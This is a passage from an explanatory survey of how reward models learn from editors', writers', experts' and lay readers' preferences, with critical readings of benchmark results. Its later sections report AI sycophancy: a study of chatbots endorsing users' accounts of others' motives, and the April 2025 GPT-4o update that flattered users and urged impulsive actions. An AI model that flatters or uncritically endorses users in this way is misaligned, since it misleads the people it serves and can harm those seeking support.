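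A follow-up, *Classifying Constructive Comments* (2020), used 12,000 crowd-labelled comments, all from The Globe and Mail. It warns that simple models rely overwhelmingly on length, which makes them easy to trick, but its best models worked well on both short and long comments. Those models were trained on specific qualities that crowd workers had ticked off, such as evidence or a personal story, rather than on picks alone.

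### Do criteria differ between news sections?

He et al. found that picks differed widely between sections of the newspaper. By their similarity measure, 73% of picks in Sports were close to the article's subject, compared with 44% in Opinion. A quarter of picks in Arts were strongly positive, compared with 9% in World. The Upshot had the longest picks, with 43% reaching 100 words, compared with 25% in the New York region section. The researchers conclude that editors in different sections apply different criteria.

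The figures don't establish this, because they compare picks only with other picks. Readers probably write more warmly about films than about wars, so picks in Arts would be more positive than picks in World even if the two sections' editors had identical tastes. Comparing picks with unpicked comments within each section would separate the editors' preferences from the readers' habits.

Interviews support the conclusion better, because moderators told Park and colleagues that they apply different criteria to different stories and communities. A reward model trained on picks from the whole newspaper would need to account for both the article and the comment, or it would learn an average standard that no editor applies.

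### Choosing a set, scoring one at a time

According to *The Comments Section*, a New York Times help page, moderators choose picks to highlight the "breadth, depth and diversity" of the conversation. Park and colleagues list five criteria that the newspaper's moderators use. Three apply to single comments: good writing and argument, relevant personal stories, and short, funny or unexpected remarks. The other two, a broad range of perspectives and an exchange between people making opposing points, apply to groups of comments. Diakopoulos likewise distinguishes relevance, fairness and novelty as criteria that depend on the article or on the other selections. He left them out of his ratings because they are harder to measure.

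A reward model scores each response alone, so it can't represent a preference about a group of responses, such as an editor's preference for highlighting one comment from each side on every article about a proposed road toll.

| | Comments available | Editor's picks |
|---|---|---|
| First article | Strong comment for the toll, weak comment for, weak comment against | Strong for, weak against |
| Second article | Strong comment against the toll, weak comment for, weak comment against | Strong against, weak for |

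Suppose also that the two weak comments are the same on both articles. On the first, the editor picks the weak comment against the toll over the weak comment for it, and on the second the editor does the reverse. The editor has been consistent, but no pair of rewards can fit both choices. The best a reward model can do is give the weak comments equal rewards, so it doesn't learn the editor's rule about showing both sides. If a third article has two strong comments for the toll and a weak one against, the reward model will rank the two strong ones highest, while the editor would have picked one from each side.

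Training a policy can magnify the loss. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/β). Suppose the starting model argues for and against the toll equally often, and arguments in favour earn a reward 1 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, editors would then prefer the argument in favour 73% of the time. With β at 0.2, this policy would argue for the toll 99.3% of the time.

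Developers who want only the single best response have a different problem, because editors pick some comments for reasons other than quality. The weak comment against the toll became a pick because the editor needed someone from that side, but it enters the training data as an example of quality. Other picks are made for reasons that don't appear in the text. Kolhatkar and Taboada note that moderators also consider the commenter's region. Moderators told Park and colleagues that they use picks to reward good behaviour and encourage more of it. *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement* (Wang and Diakopoulos, 2021) found some evidence that commenting does improve in response to picks. An editor might sensibly highlight a decent comment by a newcomer over a slightly better one by a regular, but a reward model would be trained as if the newcomer's comment were better.

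One remedy is to score each candidate alongside the comments already selected, so that a second comment making the same point gets a lower score than the first. The public record shows which picks appeared together on an article but not when editors chose them, so developers would have to guess which picks were already in place when an editor added the next.

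## How well do reward models learn from expert writers?

A newspaper editor's pick doesn't show what the editor liked about a comment. A writer's edit is more informative, because the old and new versions share a subject and most of their words, and differ where the writer saw a fault. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a family of models called Writing Quality Reward Models on such edits.

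### Turning edits into rewards

The edits come from a collection called LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). Language models wrote 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, mostly 150 to 400 words long, and trained writers revised them, making about eight changes to each. Every paragraph has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph, about a narrator waiting in a parked car for a phone call, the editor's changes included cutting a phrase about the rain drumming in time with the narrator's heart, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

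The training assumes that the edited version is better than the draft, which is reasonable because the writer was trying to improve it. But the edited version may still not be good, since an editor can remove a cliché more easily than rescue a dull idea. Picks and pairs only show which text is better, while scores also show how good each one is, so a paragraph that reaches only 4 after editing can be recognized as weak.

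Chakrabarty and colleagues turned 1,000 of the edits into two kinds of training example. In a pair example, the model sees both versions and picks the better one. Each pair appears twice, in opposite orders, so that the model can't learn to favour a position. In a score example, the model sees one paragraph and predicts its score, with a penalty equal to the squared error. The 1,000 edits therefore yield 2,000 pair examples and 2,000 score examples.

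The researchers trained reward models on pairs, scores or both. They used ModernBERT-Large, a compact model that processes text but doesn't generate it, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They also trained some Llama variants on written reasons for each judgement. The editors hadn't recorded any reasons, so the researchers had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generate them using five examples from two professional writers.

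The compact model trained on both scores and pairs did best, averaging 74.3% accuracy on the researchers' benchmark. Training on scores alone gave 73.4%, and training on pairs alone gave 67.7%. The advantage of scores over pairs is surprising because Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned scores as unreliable. But almost all of that advantage comes from one dataset with only 72 distinct pairs, and the Llama variant trained on scores alone did no better than guessing.

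### What the 74% is made of

The benchmark has 4,729 judgements from five datasets. The edit-trained model is the best compact variant in the table. The AI detector is Pangram, a commercial product that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. The researchers used it as a judge by counting the text it rated as more likely human-written as the better one.

| Dataset (judgements) | What it compares | Who decided which is better | Edit-trained model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
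|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (1,120) | Published author and AI imitation | Nobody: author assumed better | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice (144) | New Yorker stories and AI stories | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test set (1,206) | Versions of an AI-written paragraph | Professional writers | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic (300) | Published author and student imitation | Nobody: author assumed better | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
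| LM Arena (1,959) | Two AI responses | Members of the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The average gives each dataset equal weight. Counting each judgement equally instead lowers the edit-trained model's accuracy to about 70%, because LM Arena is the largest dataset.

Other general language models also did poorly without special training. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 46.0% and OpenAI's o1 51.7%, although the later o3 reached 64.3%. GPT-4o's average was below chance mainly because it chose the AI imitation over the published author more than 90% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

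The edit-trained model averages 80.1% on the four datasets that Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as expert-labelled, and 51.0% on the crowd-labelled LM Arena. However, in two of the four, Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, the labels only record who wrote each text. Experts read and ranked the texts in the other two, where the model scores 80.6% and 72.6%. These two scores better indicate how well it predicts expert judgement.

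Noise in the public votes may partly explain the LM Arena result, but o3 predicted 59.6% of the votes correctly, so they contain some pattern that the edit-trained model missed. The public may also want something different from what the editors wanted.

### Quality or human prose?

Every training pair contains an AI-written draft and a version that a person has partly rewritten. A model could do well on these pairs by recognising human phrasing, without learning what makes one human sentence better than another.

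The AI detector averaged 65.0%, slightly more than o3, without any training in writing quality. It scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror, so the edit-trained model's 99.8% on that dataset isn't evidence that it learned quality. Without Synthetic Mirror, the edit-trained model averages 67.9% and the detector 56.2%.

Art or Artifice is only a little more informative. Each prompt has one New Yorker story and three AI stories, so three of its six pairs contain the human story. If the experts always preferred the human story, a perfect AI-text detector that guessed on the other three pairs would score 75%. Pangram scored 72.6%. The edit-trained model's eight-point lead is about six pairs in total.

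On the LAMP test set, the detector was close to chance, while the edit-trained model reached 72.6%. This is good evidence that the edit-trained model learned something about what writers prefer beyond whether a text looks human. However, the test paragraphs come from the same collection as the training data, so this was the easiest test for it to do well on.

Style Mimic contains no AI text. Master's students in creative writing imitated paragraphs by authors such as Zadie Smith and Haruki Murakami, and the model had to score the original higher. The compact model did so 67.3% of the time, which is better than chance given a margin of error of about seven or eight points on 150 distinct pairs. But the best Llama variant, trained on the same edits plus written reasons, scored 100.0% on Synthetic Mirror and only 43.0% on Style Mimic. It had apparently learned to distinguish human prose from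 machine prose, but not a prize-winning author's prose from a student's.

Models succeeded at Style Mimic without expert edits. o1 scored 68.7% with no special training, and GPT-4o reached 67.3% after seeing five examples. The labels on some pairs are also doubtful, since a good student will sometimes write a better paragraph than a famous author.

Chakrabarty and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a study with nine professional writers. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Another model, trained on the LAMP edits to revise text, produced 20 new versions of each draft. The researchers discarded any version that the reward model scored below the draft. For each draft, three writers then ranked the original, a random remaining version and the version with the highest reward.

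The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft. Choosing a version by reward therefore helped more than revision alone. The writers and the reward model agreed on 66% of comparisons, and on 72.2% when the reward gap exceeded one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when it was more than three points.

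AI wrote all three texts, so the reward model couldn't succeed by picking the one a human wrote. It may still have rewarded text for looking less like typical AI writing. That probably improves a clumsy draft, and the writers seem to have thought so. But a policy trained heavily on this reward could learn to avoid the habits that editors remove from AI text without learning to write anything worth reading.

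The researchers concluded that the model had not fully learned to reward better human writing. They retrained it after adding 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, all scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative-writing students, all scored 7.5. The retrained model gave other paragraphs by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with medians of 4.8 to 6.6 for paragraphs that language models wrote from short prompts. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because every wholly human-written paragraph in the training data had a score of at least 7.5. Retraining could have strengthened the shortcut that the researchers needed to rule out, which is rewarding text because a human wrote it.

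### When the contrast is too easy

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, ran into this shortcut while training a reward model for stories. In preliminary experiments, they paired human stories with AI stories and labelled the human ones as better. Training converged quickly, but the model performed worse. They blame the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of story. They give no figures for these experiments.

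The Bradley-Terry formula explains why an easy contrast can stop a model from learning. For each pair, the training pressure to widen the reward gap equals one minus the probability the model already gives the right answer. At a gap of 0, this pressure is 0.5. Once some surface feature of human prose has produced a gap of 5, the pressure is below 0.007, or about 75 times weaker. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair about plot or character, even if the pair contains useful information about both.

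To prevent a reward model from relying on recognising human prose, Xia and colleagues trained on pairs of machine-written continuations. They gave two language models the same opening of a human story, but showed only one of them how the human author had continued it. They labelled that model's continuation as better, assuming that seeing the author's version had improved it, and checked this assumption on only 20 pairs. They also had a language model damage human stories in limited ways, for example by rewriting only the ending, and labelled the originals as better.

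Xia and colleagues then tested reward models on 1,133 sets of four stories, where guessing would find the preferred story 25% of the time. Their best model chose correctly 75.0% of the time, GPT-4o 66.3%, and the Writing Quality Reward Model 24.0%. This suggests that learning to polish a paragraph doesn't teach a model to choose between whole stories. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the test labels began as votes by four language models, which people then checked, and more than half of Xia and colleagues' training pairs also had labels from a language model. Their model may have scored well partly because it learned language models' preferences.

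### Votes and readership

Expert labels are expensive, while websites already record what millions of readers like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses upvotes from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing, with the more popular story in each pair labelled as better.

Older stories have had longer to collect upvotes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The longer story was more popular in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until that share fell to half. These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model stopped improving at 65% accuracy without the time correction, and at 70% with the time correction but no length correction, even though one of these uncorrected datasets had over a million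 pairs. In the second case, the model also usually scored the longer story higher.

The best reward model trained on the corrected pairs predicted 78% of the test votes, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general model that Fein and colleagues tried. They also read 50 pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones often felt dry. Votes evidently reflect some real qualities of the writing, but they also depend on an author's reputation and on forum users' sense of humour.

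The reward model's ability to predict preferences transferred only weakly to AI-generated stories. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers generated stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, then asked crowd workers to compare the stories with the highest and lowest rewards. The workers chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, even though these pairs should have been the easiest to agree on because they had the largest reward gap for each prompt.

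Fein and colleagues also tested their model on the five datasets in the table. It scored 66.8% on Style Mimic, almost the same as the model trained on expert edits, so a model can learn from ordinary readers' votes to tell an admired author from an imitator. On the other four datasets it scored between 47% and 54%. The gain from expert edits came on AI-written text. This could be because experts notice faults that Reddit users overlook, or because the LAMP collection contains AI text while people wrote the Reddit stories in LitBench. Since both the judges and the texts differed, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

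Xia and colleagues used readership counts for about 6,000 of their pairs. They took stories from Douban, a Chinese website, paired those of the same genre or from the same author's column, and labelled the one with more readers as better. Readership is a cruder signal than votes because people start a story before they know whether it is good, and a strong title or famous name can attract readers to a poor story. They don't report how a model trained on these pairs alone would perform, so their success is weak evidence that readership counts are useful.

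### What remains after matching length and correctness

If the worse text in a writing test also contains mistakes, a model can pass by spotting them, which makes the result hard to interpret. To avoid this, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and software removed those with serious errors. Eleven expert annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ greatly in length.

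Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% across both languages. Three models that reason in writing before choosing averaged about 65% across both languages, and the best of them reached 81.8% on English alone. The 52.7% and 81.8% figures are not directly comparable, although the paper's summary presents them side by side.

Even the corrected gap is hard to attribute to reasoning. The best reasoning model scored 81.8% in English, while another of the same size and family, built on a different base model, scored 56.8%. General language models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't. The standard reward models include one designed for mathematics, and its English results match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One standard reward model scored 62.6% in English, far too high to be chance with 1,200 pairs.

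The benchmark's controls are also imperfect. The preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, so a model could still learn something from length. Ying and colleagues also stress that the models are unstable across genres, with one scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But most of the Chinese poetry results are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the test used only about eleven poems.

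Other experiments also give conflicting results about reasoning. For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected over 4,000 pairs of story continuations judged by professional screenwriters. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between continuations and explain its choices, then kept about 1,400 pairs where it agreed with the screenwriters regardless of which continuation came first. They trained a model to imitate those explanations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others labelled by a consensus of language models.

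On 500 new pairs judged by screenwriters, the reasoning model scored 68.3%, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini itself. This seems to clearly favour reasoning, though the description of the data leaves room for doubt. The screenwriters' judgements are central to the main text, but according to an appendix, the training data for both models came from language models. The standard model may therefore have had little chance to learn from screenwriters.

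In LitBench, by contrast, adding reasons written by GPT-4.1 lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%. A model that learns to imitate poor reasons may judge worse than one that gives none. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that machine-written reasons helped their Llama models, but the compact model that gave no reasons still beat them all. Reasoning seems to help some models learn expert taste, but they still need good labels.

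### Specialists outside creative writing

Expertise might be more useful where answers can be wrong. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency to judge languages other than English. Those who judged general questions had no such requirements.

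The researchers trained reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a model scores a sound response above one with a fault, sometimes as small as a single wrong word. JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct answer to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench coding | JudgeBench coding |
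|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% | 63.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 68.5% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% | 65.5% | 54.8% |
| All three | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% | 69.3% | 66.7% |

Adding data from the two specialist groups to the general data raised accuracy on both benchmarks. The science and mathematics data alone roughly matched the general data with about a quarter as many comparisons. Both results are encouraging, but the specialists judged different questions from the general annotators, so the gain could come from harder questions, greater variety or, in the combined model, more data. A fair test would have specialists and non-specialists label the same questions.

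The model trained on software engineers' labels scored lowest on JudgeBench's coding questions. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only 42 questions, so it got about two fewer right than the general model. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that it did poorly because they had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks reward only correctness.

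RM-Bench supports this explanation. On its easy questions, where the better response is also longer or more neatly formatted, the code-trained model scored 94.0%, the highest of any model. On the hard questions, where the worse response is the longer or neater one, the code-trained model's score fell to 52.2%, while the model trained on general data fell from 90.4% to 67.5%. The engineers had good reason to reward readable, well-commented code, but the reward model still needs to learn that neat code with a bug is worse than untidy code that works.

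The researchers also used their reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B. Training with the reward model built from all three groups raised Llama's score from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark in which another language model judges the answers. An older reward model, built without these specialists, raised it to 80.7. A reward model trained only on the multilingual data raised it to just 69.8, although that model had the highest RM-Bench score of the standard reward models, at 82.4%.

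The multilingual reward model was much less affected by length than the combined model. When the worse response was made longer, the multilingual model's accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the combined model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. Fein and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour length and style, so part of the combined model's success on Arena Hard may come from a bias it shares with the judge.

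## Do professionals prefer what readers and users prefer?

The reward model trained on writers' edits predicted professional judgements much better than it predicted public votes, but the professionals and the public had read different texts. A fair comparison needs both groups to judge the same texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, 2026) ran such a comparison using imitations of 50 acclaimed authors.

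### Two groups, the same passages

Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, 27 of them current or recent students on American master's programmes in creative writing. A writer who chose to imitate Ottessa Moshfegh, for instance, received 20 excerpts from her work, a description of her style and a detailed summary of a passage from one of her novels, and then wrote that passage in her style. The passages ran from 200 to 450 words, and the writers had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author. Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions.

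In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which was judged against all three human versions.

The 28 writers also served as the expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The researchers did not tell either group which passages were written by AI. Three experts and five lay judges compared each human passage with an AI one, and the majority decided. When judging style, they also saw the author's original.

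| AI passages from | Question | Experts chose AI | Lay judges chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Which is better written? | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted models | Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is better written? | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 81.1% | 80.0% |

With prompted models, experts thought the human passage was better written in 82.7% of pairs, and the two groups' preferences differed by 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gap fell to 6.7 points, mainly because experts switched to preferring the models' passages. The change of model doesn't explain this, since experts had preferred GPT-4o's passages in only 12% of comparisons when the researchers prompted it without fine-tuning.

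The paper's summary overstates lay judges' preference for AI writing by describing it as consistent. The judges slightly favoured the human passages on style when the models were only prompted, and 56% of 150 pairs is too close to half to establish a preference on quality.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the same experiment, so it is not separate evidence. However, its current version has a larger group of 516 lay judges, who did prefer the prompted models' writing on quality, though not on style. The paper also cites a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

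The larger sample also makes the two groups look further apart after fine-tuning. Counting individual judgements instead of majorities, experts chose the fine-tuned model's passage as better written about 58% of the time and lay judges about 70%, a gap of 12 points. (The paper gives odds ratios of 1.87 and 5.42. Its analysis enters each judgement twice, once for each passage, so these ratios are the squares of the ordinary odds. The square root of 5.42 is about 2.3, and odds of 2.3 to one are a 70% chance.)

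The experts' preference for the fine-tuned model is also less certain than the lay judges'. The range within the margin of error is about 52% to 63%, which accounts for repeated judgments by the same person but not for repeated judgments of the same passage. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so a few unusually good ones could have shifted the result.

For a reward model, the disagreement over the prompted passages matters most. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the experts' majority verdicts imply a reward about 1.6 higher for human prose than for prompted AI prose, while the lay verdicts imply one about 0.2 lower. Reward models trained on the two sets of verdicts would therefore push a policy in opposite directions, and the developers' choice of whom to hire would determine which.

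### What each group said it liked

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying why. Experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, particular images and the rhythm of sentences. They also quoted the passages more often.

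In one pair, a human and the fine-tuned model each imitated Tony Tulathimutte's account of a man who comes out as gay in an email to everyone he knows. All three experts preferred the model's version, and one praised its "idiosyncratic narrative voice", full of internet slang. A lay judge chose the human version because the model's was hard to grasp and needed rereading. All three experts had also preferred the same human version to one by prompted GPT-4o. They objected to GPT-4o's overworked comparisons, such as weeks that stretched out like overcooked spaghetti, and to an ending that explained what the reader had just read.

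Ease of reading is reasonable to want, but it can conflict with the task. A lay judge complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. A reward model trained on that judgement would learn to penalize a policy for doing what the user asked.

The difference in explanations may come partly from pay rather than expertise. Experts averaged 126 words and lay judges 79, but experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while lay judges earned about $15 an hour, and better pay might have led experts to read more closely. Lay judges also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, which suggests widely differing tastes, inattention or both. Inattention can't explain their preference for the fine-tuned model, though, because careless choices pull the result towards 50%.

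The experts may also have been reacting to something other than quality. Pangram, the AI detector from the earlier tests, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts chose a prompted passage less often the more machine-like Pangram rated it, and this relationship largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the relationship, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could be faults that those features don't capture, or experts could have recognised AI prose and marked it down for being AI-written.

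Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases where they had chosen AI writing. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have preferred an easier passage to a more unusual one. If so, experts comparing short passages one after another can fall back on lay judges' criteria. But by then the writer knew that a machine had written the passage and had a motive to disown the choice. Several others now placed the value of writing in the process and intention behind it, which a reward model given only the finished text can't reward.

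The experiment used 450-word passages, which show style but hardly any of the plot or structure that many people may read novels for. The experts and the writers they judged also came from American programmes, and this shared training might explain some of the experts' 82.7% preference for the writers' work. It can't explain why the same experts then preferred the fine-tuned model. However, the model had trained on an author's complete works while the writers had 20 excerpts, and the task was to imitate that author, which good writers don't necessarily do well.

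### Comfort and agreement

People who ask a chatbot for emotional support may feel better without noticing why. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) distinguishes three things that a response can do. Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner to humiliate them. A response can soothe by acknowledging that the cancellation hurt. It can reframe by suggesting that the friend may have had another reason. It can also endorse the writer's interpretation by agreeing that the friend meant to humiliate them.

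Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then marked the responses for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups.

The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the model did by default. The therapist also reframed more and endorsed slightly less, while the friend endorsed more and reframed slightly less. The friend's rate of agreeing with the writer's explanation of events was 13 percentage points higher than the therapist's. It seldom did so by heightening the writer's emotions. Most of the extra endorsement was calm agreement about what had happened or who was to blame, which is easy to mistake for sympathy.

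Two raters with clinical training then marked 60 of the responses, and 94 American adults from Prolific marked a set of 90 that included those 60. Both clinical raters found endorsement in 30 responses, and a majority of lay raters noticed it in 18 of those (60%). The lay raters caught 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing that both clinical raters had marked. They also rated the three kinds of response about equally helpful on a scale from 0 to 4, with averages of 2.87 for the friend responses, 2.78 for the therapist responses and 2.73 for the default responses.

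Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings have a blind spot, and the lay raters did miss a lot. But with only 30 instances of endorsement, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so endorsement may be no harder to notice than reframing. The clinical raters also agreed with each other least about endorsement, which makes the correct answers for it less reliable.

The helpfulness ratings may also have been similar because the friend and therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations across the full set of responses. Even raters who noticed endorsement and disliked it might have rated the two only slightly apart. Comparing the ratings of people who noticed the endorsement in a response with those of people who missed it would be more informative. The raters were also reading about strangers' troubles, and someone in distress might value agreement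 more.

Chi and colleagues found that a behaviour professionals are trained to look for had little visible effect on what users said they liked. They did not ask the clinical raters which response they preferred, so the study doesn't show that professionals and users choose differently. They also note that endorsement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly, and they did not measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off.

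Still, a reward that neither favors nor penalizes endorsement does nothing to discourage it, and a reward that slightly favors it could make it more common. Suppose users choose an endorsing response over an equally warm alternative 52.5% of the time, a preference few studies would detect. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then 0.1. With the drift penalty β set at 0.2, as in the road-toll example, the optimal policy's odds of endorsing would be about 1.65 times the starting model's.

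### The GPT-4o update

A well-known failure of this general kind began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. OpenAI wrote the following week that it had flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked fine. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI decided that their impressions were not enough to hold back an update that was doing well on everything it measured, and released it. The software developer Willison (2025) described OpenAI's decision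 to overrule its testers on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests as the biggest miss of the launch.

The testers correctly sensed that something was wrong but did not identify what it was. OpenAI reports that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The company's release checks also included no evaluation for sycophancy, so no measurement backed up the testers' unease. We hear about these testers because the update failed. It is hard to say how much weight a vague objection deserves without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well.

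The conflict in this episode may also be between users' immediate and later judgments, not only between experts and users. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, which a user reproduced on the company's forum under the title *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. ChatGPT's training draws on such feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. A person can sincerely like a flattering answer today but object to a month of them. Users' later judgments might have revealed the problem without any experts, though after more people had been exposed to it.

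### Whose preference should define the reward?

One answer is that the intended audience should decide, because the response is for them. A professional who finds a story clichéd has not shown that general readers didn't enjoy it. Professional taste can also be narrow. One writer told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that a master's programme pushes people to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way", and another compared the sameness of AI prose to that of American writing programmes. In the copyright paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the college-educated lay judges are closer to the book-buying public than the writers are. A reward model trained on the choices of a few dozen writing-programme graduates could impose one school's taste on millions of users.

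The opposing view is that users can't reward qualities they can't judge. Someone who asks about a drug dose can tell whether the answer is clear and polite, but usually not whether the number is right. Training on their choices may therefore favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Popular reader comments were also more often toxic than editors' picks, which makes popularity an imperfect guide to quality.

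These positions partly agree, because most people who defend expert judgement would say that it serves the audience. A useful test is whether users would change their choice if someone pointed out the fault the expert saw. Nearly everyone would reject an answer after learning that it gives the wrong drug dose, so the expert's label adds a fact that users would want the reward to reflect. But many readers who learn that a phrase is a cliché will still enjoy the story, and in that case the label replaces their taste with the expert's. Developers could run this test fairly cheaply by showing lay judges an expert's written reasons and letting them choose again. Some judges would defer to the expert's status, so the reasons should appear without a name or title.

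By this test, the audience has the stronger claim in light fiction, marketing copy and everyday correspondence, which are written mainly for the reader's reaction. Experts have the stronger claim in medicine, law and programming, at least on whether an answer is correct. The same is true of translation, because people who need a translation can tell whether it reads smoothly but usually can't check it against the original for errors such as a missing "not".

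For literary writing, the right judge depends on the request. If a user wants something enjoyable to read on a train, a lay judge's complaint about long sentences is good evidence. If the user asks for a passage in the style of David Foster Wallace, the judge needs to know how Wallace wrote. The audience for serious fiction in a literary magazine may well resemble the 28 writers more than the people on Prolific.

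Emotional support is the hardest case. Users know best whether a response comforted them, but clinicians are better placed to notice when it confirms a user's guess about someone else's motives without enough evidence. Users may still want that agreement after a clinician has explained the risk. Chi and colleagues did not measure harm, so the clinicians' claim that such agreement is harmful relies for now on plausible reasoning about how repeated agreement affects people. The GPT-4o episode gives some support to that reasoning, although OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour and not its effects on particular users.

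The result of pooling the two groups' labels would depend on how many came from each group. On the prompted passages, human prose would win overall only if experts supplied more than about 16% of the labels. The way the labelling budget was split would then determine what the policy learned about good writing, perhaps unintentionally.

It makes more sense to ask each group about what it can judge. Chi and colleagues recommend using user ratings to measure whether a response feels helpful and clinically informed checks to assess what it does. They also suggest controlling endorsement separately in training, so that a model can acknowledge someone's feelings without adopting their account of events. A developer could, for example, train one reward model on users' preferences and another on clinicians' ratings, then subtract a penalty when the second predicts unwarranted endorsement. Someone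 would still have to set the size of the penalty, since the policy will keep agreeing with people who are wrong if it is too small and argue with people who have good reason to be upset if it is too large. The right size can't be determined from either group's choices, because users did not knowingly choose between comfort and accuracy, and the clinical raters were only asked what each response contained.

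## Do experts agree with one another?

Clinicians' ratings can correct a reward model that follows users' preferences too closely, but only if the clinicians share a standard. When two of them rate the same response differently, the model trains on contradictory labels. Developers need to know how often this happens, and whether the cause is carelessness, a vague question or a real difference of opinion.

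### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians each mark 90% of a weak model's answers as wrong. If they did so at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

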